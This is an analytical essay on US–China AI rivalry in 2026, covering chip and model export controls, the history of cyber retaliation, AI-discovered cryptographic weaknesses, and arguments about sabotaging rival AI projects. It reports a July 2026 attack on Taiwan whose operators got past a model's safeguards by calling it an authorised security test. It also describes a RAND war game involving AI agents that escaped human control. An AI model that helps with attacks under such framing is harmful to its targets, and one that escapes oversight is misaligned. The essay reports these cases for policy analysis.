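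A month later Washington restricted Chinese companies' access to rented computing power. Earlier controls had limited sales of advanced chips to China, but Chinese companies could still rent time on such chips in other countries. Since 19 November, chips for data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies have needed an American licence, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The Business Times, in *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026), cited unnamed sources who said Moonshot expected the time between its major releases to double, to a year or more, if it completely lost access to rented chips abroad.

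If that estimate is right, the November rule could affect the balance between the two blocs far more than the June order did. The order covered two models and lasted less than three weeks, while the rule could slow every future Chinese model that depends on rented chips. In the bargaining model, the rule makes the expected shift larger and longer-lasting, which gives Beijing more reason to act.

### America's allies and Russia

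For America's allies, the leap had happened inside their own bloc, so their main concern was whether they could use the model. Britain was well placed. Its AI Security Institute (AISI) helped test Fable 5's safeguards before the launch, and in July it examined Kimi K3 with its American counterpart. The Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, warned in June that frontier models could reshape cyber attack and defence within months.

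The June order applied to foreign nationals and made no exception for allies, so it treated a German hospital's engineer the same as a Chinese intelligence officer. When the controls ended on 30 June, some American organisations already had Mythos 5 back, but Anthropic was still working with the government on access for its international partners. Allied defenders had learned that Washington could withdraw their tools in an afternoon, which is a fair argument for keeping an open-weight model in reserve, even a Chinese one. Access became easier on 6 October, when Anthropic opened its strongest models to security professionals who qualified for one of three tiers.

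The evidence on Russia concerns hackers, not government policy. Anthropic's September threat report described misuse of Claude by Russia-linked groups, as Martin notes, but this does not show how the Kremlin judged Mythos.

### Which of these were responses to Mythos?

| Date in 2026 | Measure | Stated concern | Type of response |
|---|---|---|---|
| From April | Project Glasswing (Anthropic) | Mythos-level attacks | Defence |
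| Spring | Chinese request for access | Getting Mythos | Informal negotiation |
| 2 June | US scheme for voluntary vetting | Security risks of advanced models | Defence |
| 12–30 June | US controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | Foreign access to these models | Trade restriction |
| 24 June | Tulongfeng and Rock Shield (360) | Mythos | Imitation and defence |
| 8 September | US advisory on six Chinese companies | Copying of American models | Defence, with a public accusation |
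| 13 September | Chen Yixin's article | Mythos and GPT-5.5-Cyber, among other risks | Public warning |
| 16 October | China's draft export controls | Misuse, among other aims | Trade restriction |
| October | US ban on Chinese AI in civilian agencies | National security | Trade restriction |
| 19 November | US rule on remote use of chips | Chinese access to computing power | Trade restriction |

Of the government measures, only the June controls and Chen's article mention Mythos. Zhou explicitly tied Tulongfeng to it, but he speaks for a company. The advisory, the agency ban and the chip rule are part of a dispute over copying and computing power that was already under way. Washington has limited chip sales since 2022, and the White House had made the distillation accusation earlier in the year. Mythos may have made officials keener on these steps by raising the value of a lead, but the order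 of events can't show that. It also can't show why China drafted its controls, which could be a reply to American pressure or simply a copy of American methods.

None of the steps that followed the announcement went beyond trade restrictions. There is no documented armed attack over Mythos, and neither government has openly accused the other of a cyberattack in retaliation for it. Reported software flaws reached a record high over the summer, but by mid-September observers had not seen a matching rise in attacks, according to Martin. Covert operations are harder to rule out, because Beijing routinely denies carrying out any, and a government that had used a Mythos-class model to get into a rival's network would have good reason to hide it.

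## Why do cyber advantages seldom lead to open conflict, and should they be kept secret?

Governments constantly break into each other's computers, but no war is known to have started over it. A cyberattack usually does less damage than a bomb. The victim may not know who was responsible and can often repair its systems instead of hitting back. These attacks also depend on secrecy, which makes them hard to use as a threat. In late 2026, after AI companies found flaws in the mathematics that protects the internet, American officials had to decide how much to reveal.

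### What sets cyber capability apart

Most cyber weapons are useful only until defenders fix the flaw behind them. In *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (2017), Lillian Ablon and Andy Bogart of the RAND Corporation studied a private collection of more than 200 zero-day vulnerabilities. The flaws lasted 6.9 years on average before becoming public, but a quarter lasted less than about eighteen months. Outsiders found roughly 5.7% of a given stockpile within a year. AI models can now find thousands of flaws in weeks, so a stockpile probably loses its value much faster than it did in 2017.

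Cyber weapons also take time to prepare. Erica Borghard and Shawn Lonergan point out in *Cyber Operations as Imperfect Tools of Escalation* (2019) that an attacker may need months or years to get into a particular network and can't be sure what the attack will do. A leader in a sudden crisis may have nothing suitable ready.

Victims are often slow to work out who attacked them. Investigators compare the code, the servers and the attackers' habits with earlier cases, and governments add whatever their spies have learned. The United States blamed North Korea for the 2014 attack on Sony Pictures within a month. Washington and London took almost eight months to publicly blame Russia for NotPetya, a destructive worm that spread from Ukraine in June 2017. By then most of the victims had rebuilt their networks. Doubt about the culprit can also give a government that would rather not retaliate a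 reason to hold back.

A cyberattack can replace an armed one. In June 2019 Iran shot down an American surveillance drone. President Trump called off air strikes at the last minute, and American forces reportedly launched a cyberattack on a database that Iran used to plan attacks on oil tankers. This let Trump respond without killing anyone, and Iran could recover without admitting how much it had lost.

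### How often do rivals retaliate?

In *The Dynamics of Cyber Conflict between Rival Antagonists, 2001–11* (2014), the political scientists Brandon Valeriano and Ryan Maness tested whether fears of cyber war were justified. They searched public reports for cyber incidents between 126 pairs of rival states and found about 110 over eleven years, involving only 20 of the pairs. Most of the incidents did little damage. Valeriano and Maness think governments hold back because they fear retaliation, harm to civilians, and the chance that a target will copy the weapon and use it against them.

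In *The Myth of the Cyber Offense* (2019), Valeriano and Benjamin Jensen used a later version of the data, which covered 272 operations between 2000 and 2016. In 89 cases, or about a third, the target retaliated with a cyber operation within a year. Of those responses, 54 were minor, such as defacing a website.

These datasets leave out operations that nobody discovered or could trace to a government. Victims also have reasons to keep their replies secret, so the true rate of retaliation is probably higher. But air strikes and invasions are hard to hide, so the absence of armed retaliation is a much firmer finding than the count of cyber replies. The best-known exception came in May 2019, when Israel bombed a building in Gaza that it said housed Hamas hackers. By then, Israel had stopped the cyberattack, and the two sides were already exchanging rockets and air strikes.

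The limited damage from cyberattacks so far may not be the only reason governments hold back. In *Escalation Firebreaks in the Cyber, Conventional, and Nuclear Domains* (2019), Sarah Kreps and Jacquelyn Schneider gave Americans descriptions of an attack on the United States, varying the means (cyber, conventional or nuclear) separately from the effects. People were less willing to escalate after a cyberattack than after other attacks with the same effects. Kreps and Schneider call this a firebreak, a line between kinds of weapon that people hesitate to cross whatever the damage.

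Members of the public answering a survey don't face the pressures of a real crisis or decide whether to retaliate. But Schneider found similar caution among officials and experts in American war games between 2011 and 2016. Players generally waited until conventional fighting had begun before launching their own cyberattacks, and they seldom responded to a cyberattack with force.

States may show less restraint if a cyberattack kills people. For *Cyber Terrorism and Public Support for Retaliation* (2022), Ryan Shandler and colleagues showed people in the United States, Britain and Israel simulated television reports of terrorist attacks on infrastructure. Cyberattacks produced strong support for retaliation only when they killed people. Real cyberattacks have killed very few people so far, so the record of restraint comes almost entirely from attacks that killed nobody.

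### Stuxnet, from use to response

Stuxnet, the worm that damaged Iran's enrichment plant at Natanz, shows how a secret advantage is used up. Most experts attribute it to the United States and Israel, though neither has officially admitted responsibility. The worm changed the speed of the centrifuges until they failed, while operators in the control room saw normal readings. Iran's engineers reportedly suspected faulty parts or their own mistakes. Around the end of 2009, Iran took about 1,000 of its nearly 9,000 centrifuges out of service.

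Stuxnet remained secret until June 2010, when a small security company in Belarus found the worm on a customer's computer in Iran. It had spread well beyond Natanz, and by the end of September it had infected about 100,000 computers. Researchers published the flaws it used, and Microsoft fixed them. In November, President Ahmadinejad acknowledged damage to a limited number of centrifuges.

Iran's first response was to replace the broken machines, which it did within months, and its total output of enriched uranium kept growing. Some American officials thought the attack had delayed the programme by up to two years. Ivanka Barzashka, who examined the inspectors' figures in *Are Cyber-Weapons Effective?* (2013), thought it had achieved much less and may have helped Iran by exposing weaknesses in its plant.

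Iran also expanded its cyber forces. In August 2012 a program called Shamoon wiped about 30,000 computers at the oil company Saudi Aramco, and American officials blamed Iran. In 2016 US prosecutors charged seven Iranians over a campaign that flooded the websites of 46 financial companies with traffic from late 2011 to mid-2013. These attacks may have been revenge for more than Stuxnet, since Washington was tightening sanctions on Iran's banks and oil exports, and another cyberattack had hit Iran's oil ministry in April 2012.

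Iran never answered Stuxnet with open military force. It had little to gain from attacking two stronger states, and by the time it understood what had happened, it was already replacing the centrifuges. Using Stuxnet had a drawback for the attackers, because anyone in the world could now study one of their best weapons.

### Hidden access and faster attacks

The evidence of restraint comes from peacetime, and some intrusions are preparations for war. In May 2023 the US government warned that Chinese state-sponsored hackers, known as Volt Typhoon, had penetrated utilities and transport networks in the United States and Guam, as Statecraft & Strategy's *A Widening Chinese Challenge in Cyberspace* (2026) recounts. American agencies later said the hackers had been inside some networks for at least five years. A water company has few secrets worth stealing, so officials concluded that the hackers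 wanted to be able to shut systems down. The United States has made similar preparations. The *New York Times* reported in 2016 that American forces had planned to disable Iran's power grid and air defences if nuclear talks failed and war followed.

*The Cyber Gap*, a September 2026 study by Ferren, Segal and Doshi for the Council on Foreign Relations, argues that China keeps this dormant access to gain leverage in peacetime and cause havoc in a conflict. It finds that American attempts to deter China have not changed its behaviour, and that American cyber operations have disrupted individual campaigns but done little lasting harm to China's capacity. The US has also repaired compromised equipment. In January 2024 the FBI announced that it had removed malware, under a court order, from hundreds of routers that the hackers were using as a relay.

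In a crisis over Taiwan, hidden access to an opponent's networks could make restraint harder. An intruder loses its access when the victim finds it, so a government that expects a war has a reason to use that access before it is discovered. The victim can't easily tell whether an intruder is there to watch or to sabotage, because both need the same access. An accidental blackout near a naval base might look like the start of an invasion.

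AI may also leave governments less time to decide what an intrusion means. *Dark models* (Lee, 2026) describes an attack on Taiwan in early July 2026 that the Israeli security company Dream called the first nearly autonomous AI attack on a government. Over four days, up to eight AI agents mapped 21 government systems, broke into at least 85 accounts and took more than 2,500 personnel records, then turned towards the nuclear safety agency and several energy companies. The operators had got past the model's safeguards by describing the attack as an authorised security test.

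Dream could not tell which model the attackers had used. Taiwan's digital ministry confirmed the intrusion but did not name a culprit or report any disruption. The incident did not escalate, though the attackers only took data. Lee argues that AI is making Chinese attacks harder to trace, partly because Chinese developers do not report criminal use of their models. Victims who cannot trace an attack might not retaliate, or might retaliate against the wrong country.

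A defender can respond to faster attacks by automating repairs, which carries little risk of war. Automating retaliation would be far more dangerous, because it would remove the months of doubt and investigation during which governments have so far decided not to escalate.

### When should a state reveal a secret capability?

Revealing a secret capability can deter a rival, but it also lets the rival adapt. In *Conceal or Reveal?* (2020), Brendan Rittenhouse Green and Austin Long argue that a state's choice depends on how easily the rival could counter the capability and on whether the state has another way to do the same job. A state should hide a capability that is irreplaceable and easy to counter, but it can reveal others without losing much.

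The evidence comes from the Cold War. In the 1980s the US Navy openly discussed hunting Soviet missile submarines in a war. The Soviet Union could build quieter submarines, but that took years, and the Navy had several ways of finding them. The United States kept Canopy Wing secret. This was a programme to disrupt the communications Soviet leaders would have used to control their nuclear forces, and it depended on weaknesses that the Soviet Union could have fixed if it had known about them. East German intelligence eventually learned of it from an American serviceman who was spying for East Germany.

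Most cyber weapons, like code-breaking, resemble Canopy Wing more than the submarine hunters. In 1927 British ministers quoted decoded Soviet telegrams in Parliament to justify breaking off relations with Moscow. The Soviet Union then switched to one-time pads, a cipher that nobody can break if it is used correctly, and Britain could no longer read the most important Soviet messages.

Unlike hiding a submarine tracker, hiding a software flaw can leave a country's own computers open to attack, because both sides often use the same software. The National Security Agency (NSA), which breaks foreign codes and protects American ones, exploited a flaw in Windows for about five years without telling Microsoft. After the NSA learned that its tool for exploiting the flaw might have leaked, it warned the company, which issued a fix in March 2017. In April an unidentified group published the tool, called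 EternalBlue. Many organisations had still not installed the fix when two worms used the tool, WannaCry in May and NotPetya in June. The worms harmed American companies and allies, and the White House later put the damage from NotPetya at about $10 billion. Western governments blamed North Korea for WannaCry and Russia for NotPetya.

### The encryption discoveries of 2026

Much of the internet's security relies on mathematical problems that are easy to set and very hard to solve. RSA, one common method, relies on the difficulty of finding the two prime numbers whose product is a given very large number. Elliptic-curve cryptography relies on a different problem and gets similar protection from shorter keys. A large quantum computer could solve both, so the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has been publishing replacements since 2024. These methods, known as post-quantum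 cryptography, rely on other mathematics.

According to *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026), Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google told the NSA and CAISI in private conversations that began in the summer of 2026 that they were making much faster progress than expected on the mathematics behind encryption. The companies had not cracked encryption, but thought they plausibly could with enough computing power.

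The NSA then reportedly asked the companies to stop. Faisal (2026), in *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports*, relays a *New York Times* report that the agency wanted any further work limited to a small team that coordinated closely with the NSA. Two anonymous sources told Reuters that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had all paused, according to Geo News' *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026). One said Anthropic's work had been on hold since October, and Google's reportedly stopped in November. VandeHei found it unclear whether every company had complied. Barrett (2026), in *NSA says it isn't slowing AI*, writes that the NSA pushed back on the reports on 8 December and said it was not slowing AI.

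The public learned of the discoveries on 2 December from two American statements that differed in tone. The NSA told the operators of classified and military systems to speed up their move to post-quantum cryptography immediately, because the discoveries, together with quantum computing, posed a "significant threat". In a joint statement with the White House cyber office and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, the NSA also said there was no "immediate and widespread threat". Reuters could not immediately reconcile the two, according to The Korea Herald's *US agency says recent discoveries by AI firms pose 'significant threat'* (2026). They may be compatible, because a weakness that nobody can exploit yet still threatens a secret that has to last twenty years if a rival records encrypted messages now and reads them later. The NSA said adversaries were already collecting such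 messages.

Eight technology companies endorsed the faster switch the same day. In *Tech Giants Unite Behind US Warning Over Quantum Encryption Threat*, Paoletto quotes a cryptography researcher who called such a warning from the NSA "quite rare". On 3 December, NIST (2026) said it remained confident in its post-quantum standards and would soon publish a faster timetable for retiring the old standards.

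Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI said in a joint statement on 5 December that researchers at each company, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The weaknesses were in the mathematics and had always existed. They did not affect the post-quantum standards and were unrelated to the lattice cryptography papers that Anthropic had published a few days earlier. The companies withheld their methods and the exact dates of the discoveries. They planned to move their own systems to the post-quantum standards by the first half of 2027, several years earlier than they had previously intended.

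A day later, Reuters reported that the NSA was considering much broader limits. People in the AI industry might need a government security clearance for sensitive cryptographic work, the agency might see significant findings first, and companies might have to stop customers from using AI to find weaknesses in encryption. Reuters could not establish whether these would be formal requirements or who would enforce them. Anthropic and OpenAI had already said they were adding safeguards to stop their models from helping develop new attacks on widely used cryptography.

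### What outsiders don't know

Neither the government nor the companies have named the affected systems. In *What to Make of the NSA Advisory*, the cryptography engineer Valsorda (2026) tried to identify them from the methods the NSA told operators to remove. He concluded that 256-bit elliptic curves, which protect a large share of internet traffic, are probably broken or much weaker than experts had thought. He thinks RSA and larger curves might work as a stopgap.

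This is an inference. The guidance does not say that any of the methods it lists have been weakened, and the NSA had not approved any of them for national security systems anyway, as Matishak and Martin (2026) point out in *Feds*. The guidance does suggest larger RSA keys as a temporary measure, which fits Valsorda's reading. In *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* (2026), the security expert Christopher Soghoian collects other hints. The chief executive of Cloudflare, an internet company that officials had briefed, advised people to assume that both RSA and elliptic curves were affected. The cryptographer Bruce Schneier heard from a source he trusted that P-256, a widely used 256-bit curve, was broken. But cryptographers may call a method broken when an attack is faster than it should be, even if the attack would still take far more computing power than anyone has.

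It is also unclear whether the NSA already knew, and Soghoian notes that only people with access to classified information can say. If it did, the companies have exposed one of its secrets, and its request for a pause may have been partly an attempt to protect other secrets. If it didn't, a few companies had overtaken the NSA, the largest American employer of mathematicians.

There is also no public evidence of what China and Russia know about the method, though they certainly know it exists. *OpenAI与Anthropic就密码学领域最新进展发表联合声明* (吕, 2026) reported the companies' statement for the Chinese business outlet Yicai on 6 December. China and Russia may also be vulnerable. SM2, China's national standard for public-key cryptography, uses a 256-bit elliptic curve, and Russia's standard for digital signatures uses elliptic curves too. If Valsorda is right that the weakness affects such curves in general,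 American intelligence might be able to read Chinese government traffic. If the weakness is specific to the curves used in the West, the danger is mostly to the United States and its allies.

### Can anyone keep mathematics secret?

In Green and Long's terms, a way to break a common cipher is a strong candidate for concealment because it is hard to replace and a rival that learns of it can change its cipher. VandeHei reports that American officials also feared China might steal the companies' work, and notes that the companies are responsible for their own security. The best argument for pausing the research as well as hiding the results is that nobody can steal a method that hasn't been worked out. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, defended government control and called code-breaking research a "huge national security issue".

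Secrecy has preserved a cyber advantage before. In the early 1970s IBM designed DES, the cipher that became the American standard. By 1974 its designers knew of a powerful attack, differential cryptanalysis, and had strengthened the cipher against it. After talks with the NSA, IBM kept the attack secret to preserve America's lead over other countries. Outside researchers published it only around 1990, so for about sixteen years the United States protected its own cipher without showing others how to attack theirs.

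That would be difficult to repeat. IBM could strengthen DES before anyone used it, but the systems now at risk are already in billions of devices. President Trump's June order on post-quantum cryptography gives the most important systems until 2030 or 2031 and the rest until 2035. The NSA warns that some equipment may need new hardware. Nobody can organise a replacement on that scale in secret, and officials could not have explained the new urgency without mentioning the discoveries.

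The December statements were therefore a compromise. The government and the companies revealed that weaknesses existed, which warns defenders, but concealed how attackers could exploit them. Foreign researchers can also infer that a search is likely to succeed, much as OpenAI's rivals could from o1. The loss to American intelligence may be smaller than the loss in 1927, because new ciphers cannot protect messages it has already recorded.

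Soghoian objects to the restrictions on research because foreign AI companies would do the work that Americans could not. "There is no way to maintain a monopoly over math," he told Reuters. Anthropic and OpenAI made a similar argument in their statement, citing the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser, and said that finding weaknesses early gives defenders time to act. Unlike Soghoian, both companies have a commercial interest in being free to do research.

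The pause also delayed Anthropic by nearly two months, according to one of the Reuters sources, who noted estimates that Chinese models are only 90 days behind. The lead is probably longer in this case, because the discoveries came from unreleased models. But even a lead of six months or a year would run out long before most organisations had replaced their encryption.

Requiring clearances would narrow the search further, because American AI companies employ many foreign experts. One source told Reuters that some non-American cryptographers could lose access to their own work. If the NSA got a first look, it would learn of each weakness before the people who need to repair it, and its code-breakers might want to delay the repair. Beijing would have good reason to see the rule as a way of collecting weapons, whatever Washington intended.

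How long a discovery stays secret depends mainly on how many others can make it. In 1973 a mathematician at GCHQ, Britain's code-breaking agency, invented essentially the RSA encryption method. The agency kept it secret until 1997, but three academics in the United States had found it independently by 1977. In 2026 researchers at Anthropic and OpenAI separately found weaknesses within months, which suggests that a third company with a similar model could do the same. But the companies have not said whether they found the same weakness, or how far apart the discoveries were.

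## Would a state sabotage or attack a rival's AI project?

No government is publicly known to have attacked a data centre to stop a rival from building more capable AI. Iran attacked Amazon data centres in Bahrain and the United Arab Emirates in March 2026, but it did so during a war with the United States and Israel that had not begun over AI. At least one American analyst has argued that Washington should consider striking Chinese data centres if China is about to pull ahead in AI, and some strategists think such threats could keep the peace.

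### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, sets out the best-known version of this idea. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a research organisation, Schmidt used to run Google, and Wang ran the data company Scale AI at the time. They define superintelligence as AI that is vastly better than people at nearly all cognitive tasks.

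A state that builds a superintelligence and keeps control of it may be able to dominate every other state. Theorists call this a decisive strategic advantage. If the state loses control of the AI, everyone is in danger. Its rivals therefore have reason to stop the project before it is finished, whichever outcome they expect. Each side knows the other would do this, so neither tries to build a superintelligence. Hendrycks and colleagues call this result Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the mutual assured destruction that deters nuclear powers from attacking each other. They think sabotage is easy enough that MAIM already describes the position of the leading AI powers.

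Hendrycks and colleagues expect a rival to begin with espionage, to find out what the project is doing. It could then covertly interfere with the training, so that the developer ends up with a poor model and may not know why. If that failed, it could launch open cyberattacks on the project's infrastructure, then physically attack the data centres, and finally threaten targets that have nothing to do with AI. They think physical attacks would probably be unnecessary.

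To keep this arrangement stable, they also propose that governments make clear to each other how they would escalate, and build the largest data centres far from cities so that an attack would kill fewer people. Governments would also need a way to tell a data centre that serves ordinary customers from one being used to try to build superintelligence.

Katzke and Futerman (2024) warn in *The Manhattan Trap* that if superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage, and states put survival first, then a government that races to build it gives its rivals a reason to go to war. According to *Why Racing to Artificial Superintelligence Would Undermine America's National Security*, an article in AI Frontiers, Chinese planners who believed that the United States was close to superintelligence could either accept permanent subordination or use force, perhaps through limited strikes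 or cyberattacks on data centres and chip factories.

### How reliable must the threat be?

The nuclear analogy is weak in one important way. A nuclear power deters an attack by threatening to retaliate afterwards, and only some of its missiles need to survive. A state that relies on sabotage has to succeed before its rival finishes the project. *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* (Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr, 2025), a RAND commentary on the proposal, is among the critiques that question how stable it would be.

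According to *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), a state that wants to deter a rival by threatening to disrupt its AI project needs red lines that it can monitor and has clearly communicated. It also needs the ability and the will to disrupt the project, and the rival has to believe that it has both.

In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) describe the usual argument for racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), which they define as AI that can do everything a highly competent person can do mentally. In their table of payoffs, a state gets 3 if nobody races and 4 if it races alone. If rivals would ruin a lone racer's project with probability s, leaving it with nothing, racing alone is worth 4(1 − s) on average. The state would then do better if nobody raced whenever s is above one quarter.

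Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum mean these numbers only to rank the outcomes, but the required probability is very sensitive to them. If winning is worth 100, sabotage has to succeed 97% of the time. A rival with a 90% chance each of noticing the project, being willing to act and succeeding would stop it only 73% of the time. This is a problem for MAIM, because the argument for it depends on winning being extremely valuable.

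Threatening something worse than a ruined project would strengthen deterrence. If the racer expects to lose 100 in the resulting war, instead of getting nothing, sabotage has to succeed only about half the time to deter it. So most of the deterrent effect may come from the danger of war, but a nuclear-armed government would be least willing to carry out that part of the threat.

### Can a rival see the project and tell when to act?

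A large data centre is hard to hide, but satellite photographs can't show what kind of model is inside it. China would need to know whether an American company was training another commercial product or something that could upset the balance of power.

A spy or a hacker could learn more, but relying on them creates a security problem. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* points out that AI projects would have to be secure enough to keep their models away from terrorists and other private groups, but not so secure that rival governments couldn't watch and sabotage them. It is hard to see how anyone could aim for that level of security. American officials already worry that China will steal AI companies' work, and the defences that prevent theft would also keep out a government that was only checking whether it had reason to worry.

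China would also have to take the danger seriously. IAPS's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* breaks the case for MAIM into three claims. The first is roughly that China would expect an American superintelligence to leave it powerless. The paper gives this about a 70% chance, mainly because China's understanding of AI is likely to improve greatly. If the other two claims also had a 70% chance each, given that the earlier ones held, the whole argument would have about a one in three chance of being right.

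A state might not sabotage or attack a rival's AI project, mainly because its own nuclear weapons would be very hard to neutralise. It can keep their control systems off any outside network, and even an ingenious attempt to disable the arsenal would probably leave dozens of warheads to fire back. A government confident of this could let its rival build a superintelligence and rely on its own missiles to deter an attack. In practice, it might not be confident enough to take that risk.

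Michael Mazarr of RAND argues in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* that MAIM has no clear threshold, and that intelligence about a rival's progress would be unreliable. One possible threshold is an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems improve AI and the improved systems then do the same work faster. Rendall and colleagues think governments would be most willing to risk war if a rival's leading AI systems were evidently undergoing one. But they also think the early stages may already have begun, because AI agents now do so much of the engineering at AI companies. Both countries may therefore have already crossed a threshold set at the start of the process without anyone reacting, while a later threshold may leave a rival only weeks to notice.

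Deterrence can work even when the threshold for an attack is ambiguous, because a developer that doesn't know exactly what would provoke one may stay well short of anything that might. Ambiguity deters a single government better than several competing companies, each of which can see that the last model released didn't provoke an attack.

### Could sabotage stop a project for long?

Early cyberattacks offer little encouragement to states considering sabotage. Within months, Iran had replaced the centrifuges it lost to Stuxnet. Sulmeyer (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Risk of Strategic Cyberattack*, finds that publicly known cyber operations have largely fallen short of strategic expectations, but he expects AI to change some of the reasons for this.

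AI may help a project's defenders at least as much as its attackers. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out that a frontier developer could use large numbers of AI systems to find and fix flaws in its own software, and that governments would probably help protect a project this important. If sabotage and cyberattacks stopped working, a state would have only missiles left, and would have to decide whether to bomb another country each time it became suspicious of a rival's project.

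Missiles are harder to stop. Hendrycks and colleagues note that developers can't currently defend above-ground data centres against the fastest missiles, and that building them deep underground would take years longer and divert a lot of money from chips. They are probably right about the buildings, but copies of the models could survive elsewhere.

Progress also comes from better algorithms and chips. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that no campaign against large data centres can stop these improvements, so a given level of capability will need less and less computing power. Developers are also learning to spread training over many sites. Eventually a project could pass the present frontier without having any single data centre worth attacking. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think deterrence could slow AI development for a time but not halt it permanently.

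The value of a delay depends on what the attacker wants from it. In the bargaining model's worked example, delaying a permanent shift in power by three months is worth less than 3% as much as stopping it, which is a small gain for an act of war. In a close race, the same delay could let the laggard catch up. But its attack would also set a precedent that its rival could follow if the laggard took the lead.

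Trade restrictions can sometimes delay a rival about as much as sabotage can, with much less danger. For example, losing all access to rented chips abroad could reportedly double the time between Moonshot's major releases. Few acts of sabotage could cause as much delay, and a licensing rule can stay in force for years. Beijing may well see such a rule as hostile, but is unlikely to mistake it for the start of a war.

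### Would the conflict stay limited?

Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine China or the United States going to war to stop a nuclear-armed rival from doing something that looks harmless, such as training software. They add that most policymakers may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction until they see some evidence of it. But they also note that the United States risked nuclear war over Soviet missiles during the Cuban missile crisis of 1962. A government might accept a similar risk to prevent a rival from gaining a decisive advantage.

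An attack could also follow from a mistake. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum imagine a government that wrongly believes its rival is training the most advanced model so far in a certain data centre, perhaps because the rival has begun hiding its work. The government considers firing missiles at the building to keep its threat credible. A working deterrent gives governments a reason to hide their projects, which makes such mistakes more likely.

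MAIM also depends on both governments believing in it. A state that doesn't think superintelligence is possible, or doesn't realise how frightened its rival is, may cross the rival's red line without knowing it exists. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum compare this to a problem from the Cuban missile crisis, when there was always somebody who hadn't been told. President Kennedy said much the same after an American spy plane strayed into Soviet airspace on the most dangerous day of the crisis.

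Taiwan makes it harder to keep a conflict over AI separate from other disputes. It produces a large share of the world's advanced chips, and China claims the island. Rendall and colleagues think a race over AI would make a crisis in the Taiwan Strait more likely to turn into a war. The fighting could cut off both countries' supply of chips even if neither side decided to attack an AI project.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think deterrence and a race to AGI would both raise the risk of nuclear war, and they can't say which is more dangerous. They are also unsure whether deterrence would make AI safer. Slower progress would give researchers more time to make AI systems do what their designers intend. But two states sabotaging each other would also want AI systems that are good at beating an adversary, and training for that could produce systems that seek power. They think the case for deterrence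 is strongest if a catastrophe or a rival's decisive advantage looks imminent and no alternative is ready. Otherwise they prefer enforceable agreements, which carry less risk of escalation.

### Does the leader or the laggard have the stronger motive?

In *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, RAND researchers Burdette and Demelash (2025) examined three scenarios in which a state might start a preventive war over AGI. They found that the probability of war was low in absolute terms, but that a state was more likely to attack to preserve its own monopoly on AGI than to prevent a rival from getting one. RAND's later version, *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, has the same finding. MAIM's supporters, by contrast, mostly worry about an attack by the side that is behind.

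Their framework has four variables, which Clark (2025), in *Import AI 430*, quotes from the later version:

- what kind of shift in the balance of power the state expects
- how well the available forms of preventive action would work
- what those actions would cost
- whether the state thinks conflict with the rival is inevitable, which includes the fear that the rival will make excessive demands

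A state is most likely to sabotage or attack a rival's AI project when its leaders believe that AGI will bring explosive economic growth and a decisive military advantage, especially if they also expect the change to be fast and the first state's advantage to last. They must also expect the rival to use that advantage against them, and think that the benefits of using force to prevent this outweigh the harms. A larger and faster expected change gives a state more reason to act, but a faster one also leaves it less time to find a form of attack that would work. Between nuclear powers, the likely harms of using force weigh against an attack regardless of the other conditions.

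The finding about monopolies is plausible for two reasons. A state that already has AGI knows what the technology can do, while a laggard has to act on a forecast. The state with AGI may also expect its AI to help it attack and to protect it from retaliation, so it would have less to fear from a war. Schub's finding about dominant states and weak but rising rivals also supports this view. The best historical test is evidence against it, because the United States had a nuclear monopoly for four years and didn't attack the Soviet Union. But American planners doubted that their few atomic bombs would force a surrender, and a state with AGI might be much more confident.

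If RAND is right, the leader needs reassurance as well as the side that is behind. The months after a breakthrough, when the leader has the new capability and can see its rival catching up, could be more dangerous than the months before it. For the United States and China in 2026, the two periods might be the same few months, because the lag between their public models is so short.

Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, infers from this analysis that people who warn governments about powerful AI may be raising the risk of war, because leaders are more likely to launch a preventive attack if they believe AI will be immensely powerful. Keeping governments ignorant would not solve this for long. Once a model did something impossible to ignore, they would have to respond with no plans and little time.

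### What players do in war games

War games offer some evidence on how officials might react, although nobody has faced the real decision. RAND has run a series of exercises called Day After AGI, in which participants advise the US government after an imagined breakthrough or disaster. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) reports on one scenario, Two Moonshots. The participants' advice depended on how much time they thought the government had to respond, and that depended on what they thought an AGI was. Those who believed the first state to get AGI would have an advantage wanted a more aggressive response, which the government could carry out only by bypassing its normal procedures.

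This fits RAND's view that beliefs about first-mover advantage matter more than the technology itself. Players given the same scenario disagreed about how urgent it was. Skipping normal procedures is also worrying, because those procedures are a government's best chance of noticing that it is about to attack the wrong target.

RAND's *Infinite Potential* report on the Robot Insurgency scenario describes another exercise, in which players acted as the cabinet-level committee that advises the president on national security. They had to recommend a response to a worldwide cyberattack by AI agents that had escaped human control. One of their main needs was to find out who or what was responsible, because the international response depended on it. A government that mistook escaped agents for a foreign operation could retaliate against a country that was itself a victim.

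In Intelligence Rising, a game about the long-term development of AI, players act as governments and companies. In 2024 its organisers reviewed 43 sessions held over four years. Players often reached international agreements but had trouble maintaining them, and races between players tended to be destabilising. Security against theft and cyberattack was important throughout, and an unexpected crisis could change the course of a game. Much of this evidence comes from the facilitators' own observations, so it is better for identifying possibilities than for estimating how likely they are.

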